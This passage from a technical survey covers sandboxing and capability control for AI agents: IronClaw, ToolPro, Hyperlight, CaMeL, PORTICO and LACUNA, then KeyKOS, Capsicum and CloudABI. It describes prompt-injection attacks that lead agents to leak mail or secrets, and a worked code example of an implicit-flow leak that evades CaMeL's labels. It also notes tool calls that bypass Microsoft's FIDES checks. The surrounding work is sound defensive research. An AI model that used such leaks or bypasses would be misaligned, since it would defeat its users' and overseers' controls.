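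Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on IronClaw 0.24.0. Seven succeeded, five failed and four didn't apply. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw. The seven that worked on IronClaw were ordinary chat messages, such as a request to reveal another user's secret or to change the agent's configuration file. None involved a malicious WebAssembly tool, so they provide little evidence of how strong the sandbox is, but they show how much an attacker can achieve without attacking it. One attack got the agent to fetch an arbitrary web page, possibly through IronClaw's built-in web tool, which has its own checks but no list of permitted hosts.

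NEAR AI has since rebuilt IronClaw. The May release notes, NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v0.28.0* (2026), record that the new code sends web requests from both WebAssembly tools and MCP connections through the same outbound path. This code became the basis of version 1.0.0 in July. NEAR AI's *ironclaw-v1.0.0* (2026) states that this version reaches MCP servers through extensions. The change should let IronClaw control which MCP servers the agent contacts and what it sends them, but IronClaw can't control what a server on another machine does after receiving a request.

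### ToolPro: sending the program to the service

IronClaw protects a user from tools. ToolPro uses WebAssembly for the opposite purpose, to protect a web service from programs that its users' agents send. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Endpoints*, designed it to save time. In ordinary code mode, the program runs on the agent's side, and each call still crosses the network. With ToolPro, the agent sends the whole program once and the service runs it:

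1. A model on Ana's side writes a program in Rust, using the service's list of operations. Her agent checks roughly that the program contains the operations and loops the task needs.
2. The service rewrites the program into a restricted form, a step called projection. Every contact with the outside becomes a call to a single function, `CALL`, which takes an operation, its arguments and a label, READ or WRITE. Projection also removes unsupported libraries and rejects programs that use threads, exceptions or unsafe memory operations.
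3. The service compiles the result to WebAssembly and runs it in Wasmtime. `CALL` is the program's only way to affect anything outside its own memory.
4. If the program fails to compile or crashes, a model repairs the faulty part, using the compiler's messages or a record of the calls made so far. After a fixed number of attempts, ToolPro gives up and the agent makes the calls one at a time.

Repair creates a problem when part of the work is already done. Suppose Ana's program adds ten books to the club's reading list and crashes after the fourth. Running the repaired program from the beginning would add the first four books twice. (The version of micropython-wasm that reruns earlier code has this fault.)

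ToolPro therefore keeps a log of every completed write, with its arguments and result. When the repaired program repeats the call to add the first book, ToolPro finds the matching entry and returns the stored result without contacting the reading list. It does the same for the next three books and then adds the remaining six. ToolPro uses each log entry at most once per run, so a program can still make two identical writes on purpose. It always sends reads to the service again, because repeating them changes nothing.

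This works only if the repair doesn't change the arguments or order of the completed writes. If it does, ToolPro stops and returns to single calls. Liu and colleagues prove that ToolPro sends each completed write at most once under these conditions. The proof doesn't cover a write that takes effect just before the connection fails, because ToolPro never receives the result and may not have logged the write. Services can handle this case by accepting a unique key with each write and ignoring repeats.

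`CALL` is a single host function, but it accepts the name of any operation the service offers, so a hijacked program could call the one that deletes Ana's reading list, if her account permits it. ToolPro checks that each READ or WRITE label is correct and uses the labels to decide what to replay. A service could also use them for attenuation, by refusing all writes from a program that only needs to read.

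Compiling strangers' programs is itself risky, because features such as Rust's `include_str!` copy a file's text into the program during compilation, before WebAssembly offers any protection. The projection has to reject such features, or the service has to run the compiler in a sandbox too.

### What ToolPro saved

Liu and colleagues tested ToolPro on three open-source applications: Memos for notes, Directus for databases and MinIO for file storage. Each application had one task that only read data and one that also changed it, such as altering the visibility of ten notes. The agent ran in Beijing and the service in Sydney. The baseline was an agent that called the same operations through MCP and queried the model before each call. ToolPro was faster on all six tasks and cut the data the client sent, including prompts to the model, by up to 85.3%.

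Four harder tasks required the agent to make decisions along the way. Three involved a shop's orders. In one, the agent had to update a customer's pending orders and address, and replace the items in one order if it had not shipped. The fourth combined MinIO and Memos.

| | One call at a time | ToolPro |
|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks: average time | 30.16 s | 17.91 s |
| Shop tasks: accuracy | 60% | 93% |
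| Combined task: average time | 52.68 s | 24.54 s |
| Combined task: accuracy | 20% | 80% |

The gains in accuracy are large but come from few runs. Each task was usually run five times, so the last row probably reflects one success in five against four in five.

The researchers also switched off the write log for 15 runs of the shop tasks. Average time rose from 17.92 to 21.45 seconds, and three runs fell back to single calls, compared with none before. They don't report how many duplicate writes occurred, which would have been the most direct test of the log.

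A program doesn't always pay off, because writing and compiling it takes time. ToolPro estimates the saving for a task with *N* calls as:

saving = (*N* − 1) × (network round trip + model's decision time) − time to build the program

It sends a program only if the result is positive. In a test with eight calls and a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, a leaner version of single calls took 15.30 seconds and the program took 15.60. At a delay of one second, single calls took 22.48 seconds and the program took 16.50. The two would take the same time at a delay of roughly 140 milliseconds, so an agent close to the service gains little from using a program on a task of this length.

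Writing the program takes the most build time, followed by compiling it. For the task with ten notes, the model took 7.5 seconds to write the program, the compiler took 5.2 seconds, and running it in the sandbox took 2.5 seconds. An interpreter such as MicroPython or Monty would remove the compilation step, and Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler language as future work. They measured speed and accuracy but didn't attack the sandbox, so its security depends on Wasmtime and on how carefully the service implements `CALL`.

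### Hyperlight: a virtual machine around the runtime

In IronClaw and Wassette, code that escapes from Wasmtime ends up in a process with far more access than the tool had. Hyperlight, which Microsoft released as an open-source library in November 2024, adds another barrier by creating microVMs with the hypervisor built into Linux or Windows.

An ordinary virtual machine has to start an operating system and virtual devices such as disks and network cards. As Microsoft's *Introducing Hyperlight* (2024) explains, a Hyperlight machine has only a block of memory and a virtual processor. It runs a single special-purpose program, which can call functions the host has registered. Microsoft announced a version for WebAssembly in *Hyperlight Wasm* (2025). In that version, the program is Wasmtime, and the sandboxed component runs inside it.

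An attacker who found a bug in Wasmtime would control a virtual machine with no disk or network card. To reach the host's files, the attacker would need a second bug, in the hypervisor or in one of the host functions. The host functions are more likely to be the weak point because each developer writes their own. At its release, Hyperlight Wasm had no ready-made versions of the WASI interfaces. Microsoft's sample code for network access ignores the network handle it receives and opens a socket on whatever local address the component requests. That is fine for a demonstration, but in production the virtual machine would not restrict a program's use of such a function.

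The extra barrier costs little time, according to Microsoft's own figures from 2024:

| | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Wasmtime alone | under 0.03 ms |
| Hyperlight microVM | 1 to 2 ms |
| Optimised ordinary virtual machine | over 120 ms |

Microsoft (2025) describes a conference demonstration in which Hyperlight took an average of 0.9 milliseconds to run a function in a microVM and return the result. A later Microsoft post gives a longer time, in the "low tens" of milliseconds, for creating a microVM. The set-ups may differ, but both delays are short compared with a model call.

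### Generated Python in Hyperlight

In April 2026, Microsoft released a Hyperlight package for Agent Framework, its library for building agents. The model writes a Python program, which runs in a Hyperlight sandbox without access to the host's files or network unless the developer grants it. The program calls the agent's tools through a function named `call_tool`.

Microsoft's *CodeAct in Agent Framework* (2026) reports a test in which an agent looked up discounts and tax rates and totalled the orders of eight users. Code mode reduced the time from 27.81 to 13.23 seconds and the tokens from 6,890 to 2,489. Microsoft presents these figures as the result of a single run. Code mode in any other fast sandbox would give similar savings.

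The tools run outside the sandbox, in the agent's own process. If a developer limits generated code to `api.github.com`, that limit doesn't apply to a tool that fetches web pages, which the code can still call. As is usual in code mode, the user approves the whole program at once. This approval is needed if any available tool requires it, even one that the program never calls. Microsoft recommends keeping tools that send email or spend money out of the sandbox's reach, so that the model has to request each use separately.

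The release of 12 November 2026, still a beta, documents a gap much like IronClaw's. Agent Framework's FIDES feature labels data and checks tool calls against policies, but Microsoft's *agent-framework-hyperlight* (2026) warns that calls from generated code bypass these checks. FIDES detects that the agent has run a program but not which tools the program called. The two barriers around the code don't stop these calls, because the developer has allowed them. Microsoft advises developers to put the necessary checks inside each tool.

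The package runs only on Linux and Windows machines with x86 processors, and generated code can't import Python packages installed on the host. A program has 30 seconds to run by default, but the host can't interrupt a tool that is still running when the time is up.

### Whom each position protects

Inside the agent, WebAssembly protects the user from tool developers. IronClaw keeps a malicious issue tool away from Ana's files and her GitHub token, as long as the agent doesn't have another tool for the same job with fewer restrictions.

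It protects the service's operator and other customers from programs that strangers' agents submit. Ana gains speed from ToolPro but no protection. She has to trust the service to run her program faithfully, and a hijacked program can still do whatever her account allows there.

If WebAssembly's own isolation fails, a virtual machine around the runtime still protects the host's owner and anyone else whose data is on the host. A cloud provider and its customers have more to lose from a single escape than Ana does when an agent runs on her laptop. A service that accepted programs through ToolPro could run them in Hyperlight for this reason. The virtual machine would not protect Ana's reading list from a program that had permission to delete it.

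## CaMeL, Lingering Authority and LACUNA: research on finer control

Suppose Ana's agent runs model-written programs with two bindings, one for reading her mail and one for sending it. An email with injected instructions leads the model to write a program that reads messages from her bank and sends them to a stranger. The program uses only the bindings the host granted, so the runtimes described so far would not stop it unless the developer had added an approval step.

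A host can close this gap by fixing the recipient in advance, as the chat binding fixed the room. That doesn't work for requests such as "send Ben the letter he asked for", where the program has to find the address in the mail. Researchers have tried to control access more finely in three prototypes. CaMeL tracks data from its source to its destination, PORTICO withdraws access when a step ends, and LACUNA has a compiler check generated code before it runs.

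### CaMeL: labels that follow the data

Debenedetti and colleagues, several of them then at Google DeepMind, published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but it reads only the user's request. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw the CaMeL researchers found in this proposal. An attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning false data, such as the attacker's address in place of the intended recipient's.

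Suppose Ana asks her agent to send her bank letter to the address in Ben's last email. The privileged model might write this program, in a restricted form of Python:

```python
message = get_last_email("Ben")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which address does Ben give?", message, EmailAddress
)
letter = read_file("bank.txt")
send_email(address, "The letter you wanted", letter)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which keeps a label on every value:

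1. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as untrusted, because someone else wrote it.
2. The quarantined model finds the address. The interpreter checks that the answer has the form of an email address and labels it as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
3. The interpreter reads the letter and labels it with the people who may see it, in this case only Ana.
4. Before `send_email` runs, a policy checks the labels on the address and the letter. Ana's policy might allow the call if she already trusts the address and has allowed Ben to read the letter. Otherwise, CaMeL asks her.

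The email could contain hidden instructions to forward all of Ana's mail and to give a stranger's address as Ben's. The first instruction fails because the privileged model never reads the email and the quarantined model can't send anything. The second may make the quarantined model return the stranger's address, but the policy then stops the call and Ana sees the unfamiliar address.

CaMeL is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but its capabilities are labels on data, not references to resources. Holding `letter` gives the program no right to use anything. The program calls tools by name, and the policies determine whether each call may proceed. This is a form of information-flow control, which restricts where data can go after a program has read it. A plain capability can't do this, because it controls access to Ana's mailbox but not to copies of her messages.

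### What the labels cost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, office, chat and travel tasks while reading data that contains injected instructions. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes CaMeL's published results. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one of 949 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5% to 81.4% of tasks, depending on the area. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

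*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but later tests suggest a larger drop in performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the researchers' own system.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give a clearer picture because they ran CaMeL with its policies switched on and off. They used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and ran each one three times:

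| CaMeL on banking tasks | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, both models | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |

The two-model design therefore stopped nearly all the attacks by itself, while the policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, so an attacker who studied CaMeL might do much better against the version without policies.

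The two-model design failed in one of the successful attacks, in which the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions the file contained. With the policies off, an attacker could control the agent by putting instructions in the file.

Garby and colleagues built their own agent. When it writes its plan, it can mark chosen pieces of untrusted data as trusted, before it reads any of them. It completed 36 of 48 tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in a task to pay a bill described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. A genuine bill and a forged one get the same label because they come from the same file, so a policy can only block every payment based on that file or accept the risk.

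### Gaps in the tracking

Labels can also get lost. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string. They also describe a leak that uses no copying at all. The following program is a version of it:

```python
unsure = True
rich = True
if balance > 10_000:
    unsure = False
if unsure:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("stranger@example.com", "Ana is rich")
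```

If Ana has more than 10,000 in her account, the first test sets `unsure` to false, and CaMeL labels that value as secret because it depends on her balance. The program then skips the line that changes `rich`, so CaMeL never labels `rich` as secret. The last test appears to depend only on public data, so the email goes out.

An attacker would first have to get the privileged model to write such a program, which is difficult because that model reads only the user's request. But CaMeL trusts this request completely, as Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, and Ana might paste text from a web page into it. Garby and colleagues wrote their agent in their own small language and gave machine-checked proofs that programs in it can't lose labels in this way. The proofs don't cover data that the agent has marked as trusted.

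CaMeL also needs a lot of preparation. Each tool needs a policy, which according to *CaMeLoT* (2026) is a Python function that checks one call and allows or refuses it. This makes a rule about several calls, such as a limit on total payments, awkward to write. The privileged model has to write its program before it sees any results, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add a description of each tool's output format. Willison worries more that the people who have to maintain the policies and answer approval requests may start approving everything.

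*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. False data could still misdirect the agent even though its plan was fixed in advance. For example, it could click an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice when it had planned to click a real one, and the researchers' extra checks caught only some versions of this attack.

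### Lingering Authority: access for one step

Wassette keeps a component's permissions after the task that needed them ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses the same problem within a single task. Its system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools and gives the agent temporary capabilities. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent can use at first, what it can request later, what ends each grant, and what is always forbidden.

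In his main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to two files of a Python project:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. It tries to read some notes about packaging. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests access to `src/serialization.py`, which the contract allows. PORTICO creates a handle for reading the file and another for writing it, and offers both on the agent's next turn.
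4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws both handles.
6. The agent tries to use an old handle. PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

Each handle is a capability for one kind of action on one file. Before each turn, PORTICO works out the agent's access again:

current access = (initial capabilities + grants still open) that the contract allows at this stage

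A grant ends only when PORTICO receives a trusted signal, such as the result of a test PORTICO started, a new phase in the surrounding workflow or a decision by an authenticated user. The model cannot end or extend a grant by writing that it has finished a step or needs a file for longer. Once a grant ends, the agent needs another trusted signal to regain the same access.

These guarantees depend on complete mediation, so a shell that bypassed PORTICO would defeat them. If several calls run at once, PORTICO must also check each call's handle immediately before that call takes effect.

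After any revocation, the agent keeps what it has already read. If PORTICO closed Ana's mail reader after one message, the agent could still send that message to a stranger.

### How PORTICO performed

Santos-Grueiro ran three groups of tests with Qwen3-Coder 30B, repeating each test five times. The first had 17 scenarios with forbidden resources placed within the agent's reach. The second had 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra access partway through. The third had 14 legitimate tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading material.

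| | Full access | Fixed allowlist | Sandbox | PORTICO without later grants | PORTICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions, first group | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, second group | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Tasks completed, third group | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Forbidden actions, third group | 31% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The contract that PORTICO enforced also defined what counted as forbidden, so the zeros show that the enforcement worked but not that people can write good contracts. The second row is more informative. Narrow initial permissions made most tasks impossible, and temporary grants recovered most of the loss.

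To test revocation separately, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reuse its old access, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. Six more tests with file changes, Git changes and network requests had the same result. He set up these attempts deliberately, so they don't measure how often an agent would misuse old access on its own.

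Revocation sometimes prevented legitimate work. PORTICO and all the systems it was compared with completed all 14 tasks from real projects such as Flask and Requests. In additional runs with other model set-ups, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 task and set-up combinations, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early or provided no way to renew it, and some models did not request a new one.

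Each grant also adds one turn, because the agent can't use a handle until the turn after its request. The delay is small for a task with one or two grants. Writing the contracts could take far more effort, but Santos-Grueiro did not measure that effort.

### LACUNA: checking code before it runs

CaMeL and PORTICO make their decisions while the agent is working. LACUNA does much of the checking before the model's code runs by having the model write Scala, a language whose compiler checks the type of every value. The developer leaves a gap in an ordinary Scala program by writing `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the type of result the program needs. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks the code as if the developer had typed it there. The code can use only the variables and functions available at that point.

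A type usually describes a kind of value, such as text or a whole number. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, also records in the type which capabilities a value can use. The type `String ->{mail} Unit` describes a function that takes text, returns nothing useful and may use the capability `mail`. A function of type `String -> String` takes text and returns text without using any capability, so it can't send a message or write a file.

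In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky and colleagues use these types to protect private data. Their system, TACIT, wraps private text in a container called `Classified`. A program can process the text through the container's `map` method, which accepts only functions that use no capabilities:

```scala
val letter: Classified[String] = readClassified("bank.txt")

letter.map(text => text.toUpperCase)   // accepted

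letter.map { text =>                   // rejected
  mail.send("stranger@example.com", text)
  text
}
```

The compiler rejects the second use of `map` because the function inside it uses `mail`. The program can hold both Ana's letter and the right to send mail, but it can't send the letter. If the agent tries to print the text, it gets a row of asterisks, while Ana sees the letter on her own screen. A separate model that Ana trusts can summarise the letter, and the summary stays in a container too.

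This is stricter than CaMeL's label on the letter, which a policy can compare with the recipient. If Ana wants to send the letter to Ben, the developer has to provide a function with permission to open the container, and that function must check the address.

Under TACIT, the untrusted model has to write the processing function without knowing what the letter contains. LACUNA, from many of the same researchers, lets the trusted model write new code after seeing the private text. The compiler still stops this code from using any capability that could leak the text.

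Types can also limit how long access lasts. Suppose a developer supplies a file-reading capability inside one block of a program. Generated code can read a file there and return its text, but the compiler rejects code that returns a function for reading more files later. This partly achieves what PORTICO's revocation does, but the developer must know in advance where access should end.

### When the compiler rejects an action

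Suppose a program has a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes one line that subtracts 50 and another that returns the text "remaining: 50". The compiler rejects both lines because the second returns text instead of a number, so the balance stays at 100. In Python, the subtraction would have run before the program detected the mistake.

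LACUNA sends the compiler's error message to the model, which tries again up to a set limit. If every attempt fails, the gap produces an error that the surrounding program can handle. This protects only against mistakes the compiler can find. If an accepted program sends three emails and fails on the fourth, the first three have still gone out.

The compiler also has to forbid a few Scala features that would bypass its checks, such as looking up functions by name while the program runs. External commands can also bypass the checks, because Scala's types don't apply inside them. TACIT can limit which commands an agent starts, but its developers recommend adding a sandbox where security matters.

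### Results with typed code

In TACIT's own tests, two models each went through 131 trials, most of them with injected instructions, and neither revealed any private data when the containers were on. With the containers off, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in 8 of 11 trials in which the user asked for them directly or pretended to be authorised.

Typed code did not make TACIT's agents perform noticeably worse. On two sets of simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a software-repair benchmark, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

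LACUNA's results are more mixed. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe LACUNA as on par with the ordinary agent. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected 3.2% of its programs for retail tasks but 89% for telecoms tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen too little Scala in training.

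In a test of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek's programs, and the model needed an average of 0.7 retries per question. It answered 27.1% of the questions correctly, but the test did not include a version with ordinary tool calls for comparison.

Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against LACUNA, compared with one each against CaMeL and TACIT in the same evaluation. Zhao and colleagues explain that an attacker can still misuse a capability that the task needs. If a gap in Ana's program has access to `mail` and to text outside a container, the compiler won't reject code for sending that text through `mail`.

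### What each system asks of the programmer

| | CaMeL | PORTICO | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Where the data in a tool call came from and who may read it | Whether the agent holds a current handle for the resource and action | Whether generated code has the right types and uses only available capabilities |
| When it checks | Before each tool call | Before each turn and each tool call | Before each piece of generated code runs |
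| What the programmer supplies | A policy and an output description for each tool | A contract for each task and a catalogue of tools | Typed functions for the tools, and a suitable set of capabilities at each gap |

PORTICO and TACIT are the easiest to try with existing agents because both are available as MCP servers. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new set of tools in its customer-service tests needed a few hundred more. LACUNA needs a modified Scala compiler, so it is further from everyday use. Its basic type checks work without the experimental capture checking, but its control over capabilities and private data requires it.

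None of these systems can correct a programmer's bad decision about what to allow. Santos-Grueiro tested this by changing the contract in his timeout example so that the agent could request the packaging notes. PORTICO then allowed the agent to read them, although the task had no use for them.

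## The cost of compatibility in old and new capability systems

Most existing programs are written to open files by name, start other programs and connect to any host. A capability system withholds these abilities, so old programs need extra work to run on it. KeyKOS, an operating system from the 1970s, could imitate Unix. Capsicum, which is part of FreeBSD, lets developers adapt programs one at a time. CloudABI ran only programs built for it. All three worked, but none became widely used.

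### KeyKOS: imitating Unix

According to the encyclopedia article *KeyKOS*, the system was first released in 1977, and its developers included Norm Hardy, who told the story of Tymshare's compiler. A KeyKOS program could use only the objects for which it held "keys" (capabilities). Unix programs were not written to use keys, so in July 1990 the company Key Logic began a prototype called KeyNIX, which imitated Unix on top of KeyKOS.

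When a Unix program made a system call, KeyKOS passed the call to a separate program, the Unix keeper. The keeper handled it directly or sent messages to other KeyKOS programs, which managed the files and devices. One developer wrote all this in six months, in about 16,000 lines of C. KeyKOS could run compilers, shells and the X Window System copied unchanged from the computer's existing Unix system. Networking and some less important system calls were missing.

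KeyNIX loaded new programs more than 11 times as fast as the Unix system Key Logic compared it with, but opened and closed files at a quarter of the speed. Every file and directory had its own KeyKOS program, so looking up a path took many messages. Key Logic thought a simpler design would fix this.

The larger problem was that KeyNIX reproduced Unix's ambient authority along with its system calls. The keeper held a key to the root of the file system and looked up any path a program requested. If Ana had run her grammar checker under KeyNIX, it could still have opened her SSH key. To prevent that, someone would have had to rewrite the checker for KeyKOS or run it in a separate Unix emulation containing only her letters. KeyKOS had been in commercial use for nine years when Key Logic described the prototype, but nobody develops it any more.

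### Capsicum: adapting one program at a time

Capsicum changes much less. A FreeBSD program starts with its usual access, opens what it needs and then calls `cap_enter`. After that, it can use the files and connections it already holds but cannot open others by name. According to the University of Cambridge's *Capsicum*, the feature was experimental in FreeBSD 9.0 and has been standard since version 10.0.

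Capsicum's developers adapted several programs themselves, and the work varied a great deal:

- **tcpdump**, which displays network traffic, needed two new lines, because it opens its source of traffic and then just reads from it. But it could no longer look up host names. A library tried to open a configuration file the first time it needed one, which was after `cap_enter`. The developers had to switch to a different look-up service.
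- **gzip**, which compresses files, needed 409 new lines, about 16% more code. The developers moved the compression into a confined process that receives open files from the main program. The new version at first seemed faster than the old one, because they had forgotten to pass on the compression level. The compiler gave no warning.
- **Chromium**, the web browser, needed only about 100 lines because its developers had already divided it into processes that exchange messages.

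Freeland (2025), in *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum*, similarly advises developers to open files before entering the sandbox or move the risky code into a confined process. If neither is practical, a helper called Casper can stay outside the sandbox and perform tasks such as looking up host names for the program. FreeBSD can also record each operation that breaks the sandbox's rules, so developers can see what they still have to change.

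Few developers have done this work. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, searched the source code of 30,763 FreeBSD packages and found 43 that used Capsicum directly. The search left out the core programs that come with FreeBSD, but only 3 of the 47 processes running after a clean installation used Capsicum.

OpenBSD, a related system, offers simpler mechanisms called Pledge and Unveil, which let a program list the kinds of operation and the directories it will use. On OpenBSD, 33 of 36 processes were sandboxed after start-up. The simpler design may not be the main reason for this high share, since OpenBSD is known for putting security first. Outside the core system, only about 1.5% of OpenBSD's packages used either mechanism.

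The number of lines of code needed to sandbox a program is a poor guide to the effort. Alhindi and Hallett describe gmid, a small server that needed only 28 lines for Capsicum. But gmid also runs scripts, and any program started from a Capsicum sandbox inherits the sandbox's limits, so the developer had to split gmid into two processes. Programs that Deno code starts under `--allow-run` escape Deno's limits, which makes old programs easier to run but is much less safe than Capsicum's rule.

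### CloudABI: only programs built for it

Ed Schouten started CloudABI in 2015, building on Capsicum's ideas. A program using Capsicum is unconfined until it calls `cap_enter`, but a CloudABI program is confined from its first instruction. A web server, for example, receives an open network socket and handles to its directories from whoever starts it, and has no way to request others.

Nuxi, the company behind CloudABI, left standard functions such as `open`, `fopen` and `stat` out of its C library. An old program that used them wouldn't compile until someone replaced every call. Schouten (2017) presents this as an advantage in *Whats Going on With CloudABI?*, because the compiler finds the code that needs changing. Under Capsicum, a developer might discover the same problem only when a rarely used feature failed.

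Some ports were fairly easy. LevelDB, a database library, kept all its file operations in one class, which the developers changed to hold a directory handle. Porting Python took months. Its module loader had to accept directory handles as well as paths, and even a script that printed one line needed a handle to the terminal. A Bitcoin developer ported Bitcoin's server after finding that most of the libraries it used were already available.

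CloudABI also required work from users. FreeBSD 11 supported it, but in 2017 Linux users still had to install a modified kernel, and macOS users needed an emulator.

Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* announced the WebAssembly interfaces in March 2019. By October 2020, CloudABI's own page described the project as unmaintained (Kortela, *CloudABI and its successor, WebAssembly WASI*, 2020). Nuxi says CloudABI "never got enough traction to be sustainable" and recommends WASI instead. FreeBSD removed CloudABI before version 14.0.

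Wasmtime's documentation describes WASI as "directly derived from CloudABI", but WASI's designers made it easier to adopt than CloudABI. WebAssembly runtimes work on ordinary operating systems, so nobody has to modify a kernel. Programs can also keep calling `open`, which CloudABI's C library left out. Developers still have to compile their programs for WebAssembly and cannot use features that WASI lacks.

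### Rewriting MCP servers

Wassette has brought this cost back for agent tools. Microsoft says that developers have to rewrite existing MCP servers to run in it, and calls this "a significant paradigm shift". Suppose Ana uses an MCP server that looks up words in an online dictionary. Its author would have to:

1. describe the look-up function and its types in WIT, the interface language
2. move the existing code into a function of that type and delete the code that handles MCP, since Wassette does this itself
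3. replace any library that doesn't compile to a WebAssembly component
4. compile the component, write down the permissions it needs and test it in Wassette.

This is a small job for a tool that only sends web requests, but it could be a large one for a server that runs the `git` command, because WASI has no function for starting another program. The author would need a Git library that compiles to WebAssembly, or would have to write the missing parts.

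The table compares Wassette with the other runtimes. The times come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Runtime | Languages | Third-party libraries | Shell and other programs | Start time | Memory | What an existing program must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassette | Those that compile to components, such as Rust, Go, JavaScript and Python | Those that compile too | No | Under 0.03 ms for Wasmtime alone | Limit set by the user | Becomes a set of typed functions |
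| Deno with permission flags | JavaScript, TypeScript | Most npm packages | Yes, but outside Deno's limits | About 17 ms | About 64 MB for a test server | Often nothing |
| Pyodide | Python | Many, including NumPy and pandas | No | – | – | Must avoid threads, processes and sockets |
| micropython-wasm | A small version of Python | No NumPy or pandas | No | – | Limit set by the host | Must avoid most of the standard library and use host functions |
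| Monty | A subset of Python | None | No | 1.2 ms for a session with ten commands | Limit set by the host | Must avoid missing features and use host functions |
| Dynamic Workers | JavaScript; Python starts slowly | Those bundled with the program | No | About 1 ms | Up to 128 MB | Becomes a Worker that uses bindings |
| Cloudflare Containers and Sandboxes | Any that run on Linux | Any | Yes | 2 to 3 s | Up to 12 GB | Usually nothing, apart from packaging |

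Lumenize measured the start time for Dynamic Workers on its own computer and used Cloudflare's figure for containers. It also found that larger programs start more slowly. An isolate with about 500 kilobytes of code took 8 milliseconds to start.

Deno's flags look like the best tradeoff in the table for old programs that don't need to start other programs, since such programs often run unchanged and start quickly.

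### Programs that nobody has to port

KeyKOS and CloudABI struggled because people wanted to run their existing programs. A program that a model writes to count the words in Ana's letter has no earlier version and no other users. The host can give the model a list of available functions to use. If the model uses an unsupported feature, it can read the error and rewrite the program in seconds.

The first release of Monty lacked classes. Willison didn't consider this a problem, because a model told that classes aren't supported can try a different approach. A commenter on Hacker News disagreed, saying that each gap in the interpreter takes effort the model should spend on the real problem.

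The available measurements mostly support Willison, although none tests his claim about Monty directly. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines by writing short programs in a restricted form of Python. The agent rejects programs that use classes, `while` loops, `with` blocks or certain other features. These checks rejected fewer than 1% of programs. After a rejection, the agent falls back on a standard search, so the figure shows that the model rarely breaks the rules but doesn't show whether it can recover when it does.

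ptc-runner, a library that runs generated programs in a limited language, comes closer to measuring recovery. In its developers' tests, two models got nearly every single-step task right on the first attempt. Some other programs failed because they used unsupported features or the wrong types, and the models usually corrected them on the next turn. Only 0.7% of attempts failed for good. The developers chose these tasks themselves, though, so the tasks may suit the language unusually well.

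*STELP* (2026) gives a single example of a repair. When a program called one of Python's internal methods, the system blocked it and explained the error. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote a version that did the same job without the method.

Models repair code best when the error is obvious. In tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of programming exercises, they repaired about 77% of programs that failed because of an unknown name, but only about 45% of those that gave a wrong answer. A function missing from Monty normally causes an unknown-name error, while a feature that Monty handles differently from standard Python causes a wrong answer.

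Models also seem to have more trouble with languages that are rare in their training data, as LACUNA's results with Scala suggest. A cut-down version of a popular language therefore seems a much safer choice than a new language with better security features.

Code mode saves enough tokens to pay for quite a few retries. *Beyond Plain MCP* compared it with ordinary tool calls on about 120 runs for each of three models:

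| Model | Success with ordinary calls | Success with code mode | Tokens per task with ordinary calls | Tokens per task with code mode |
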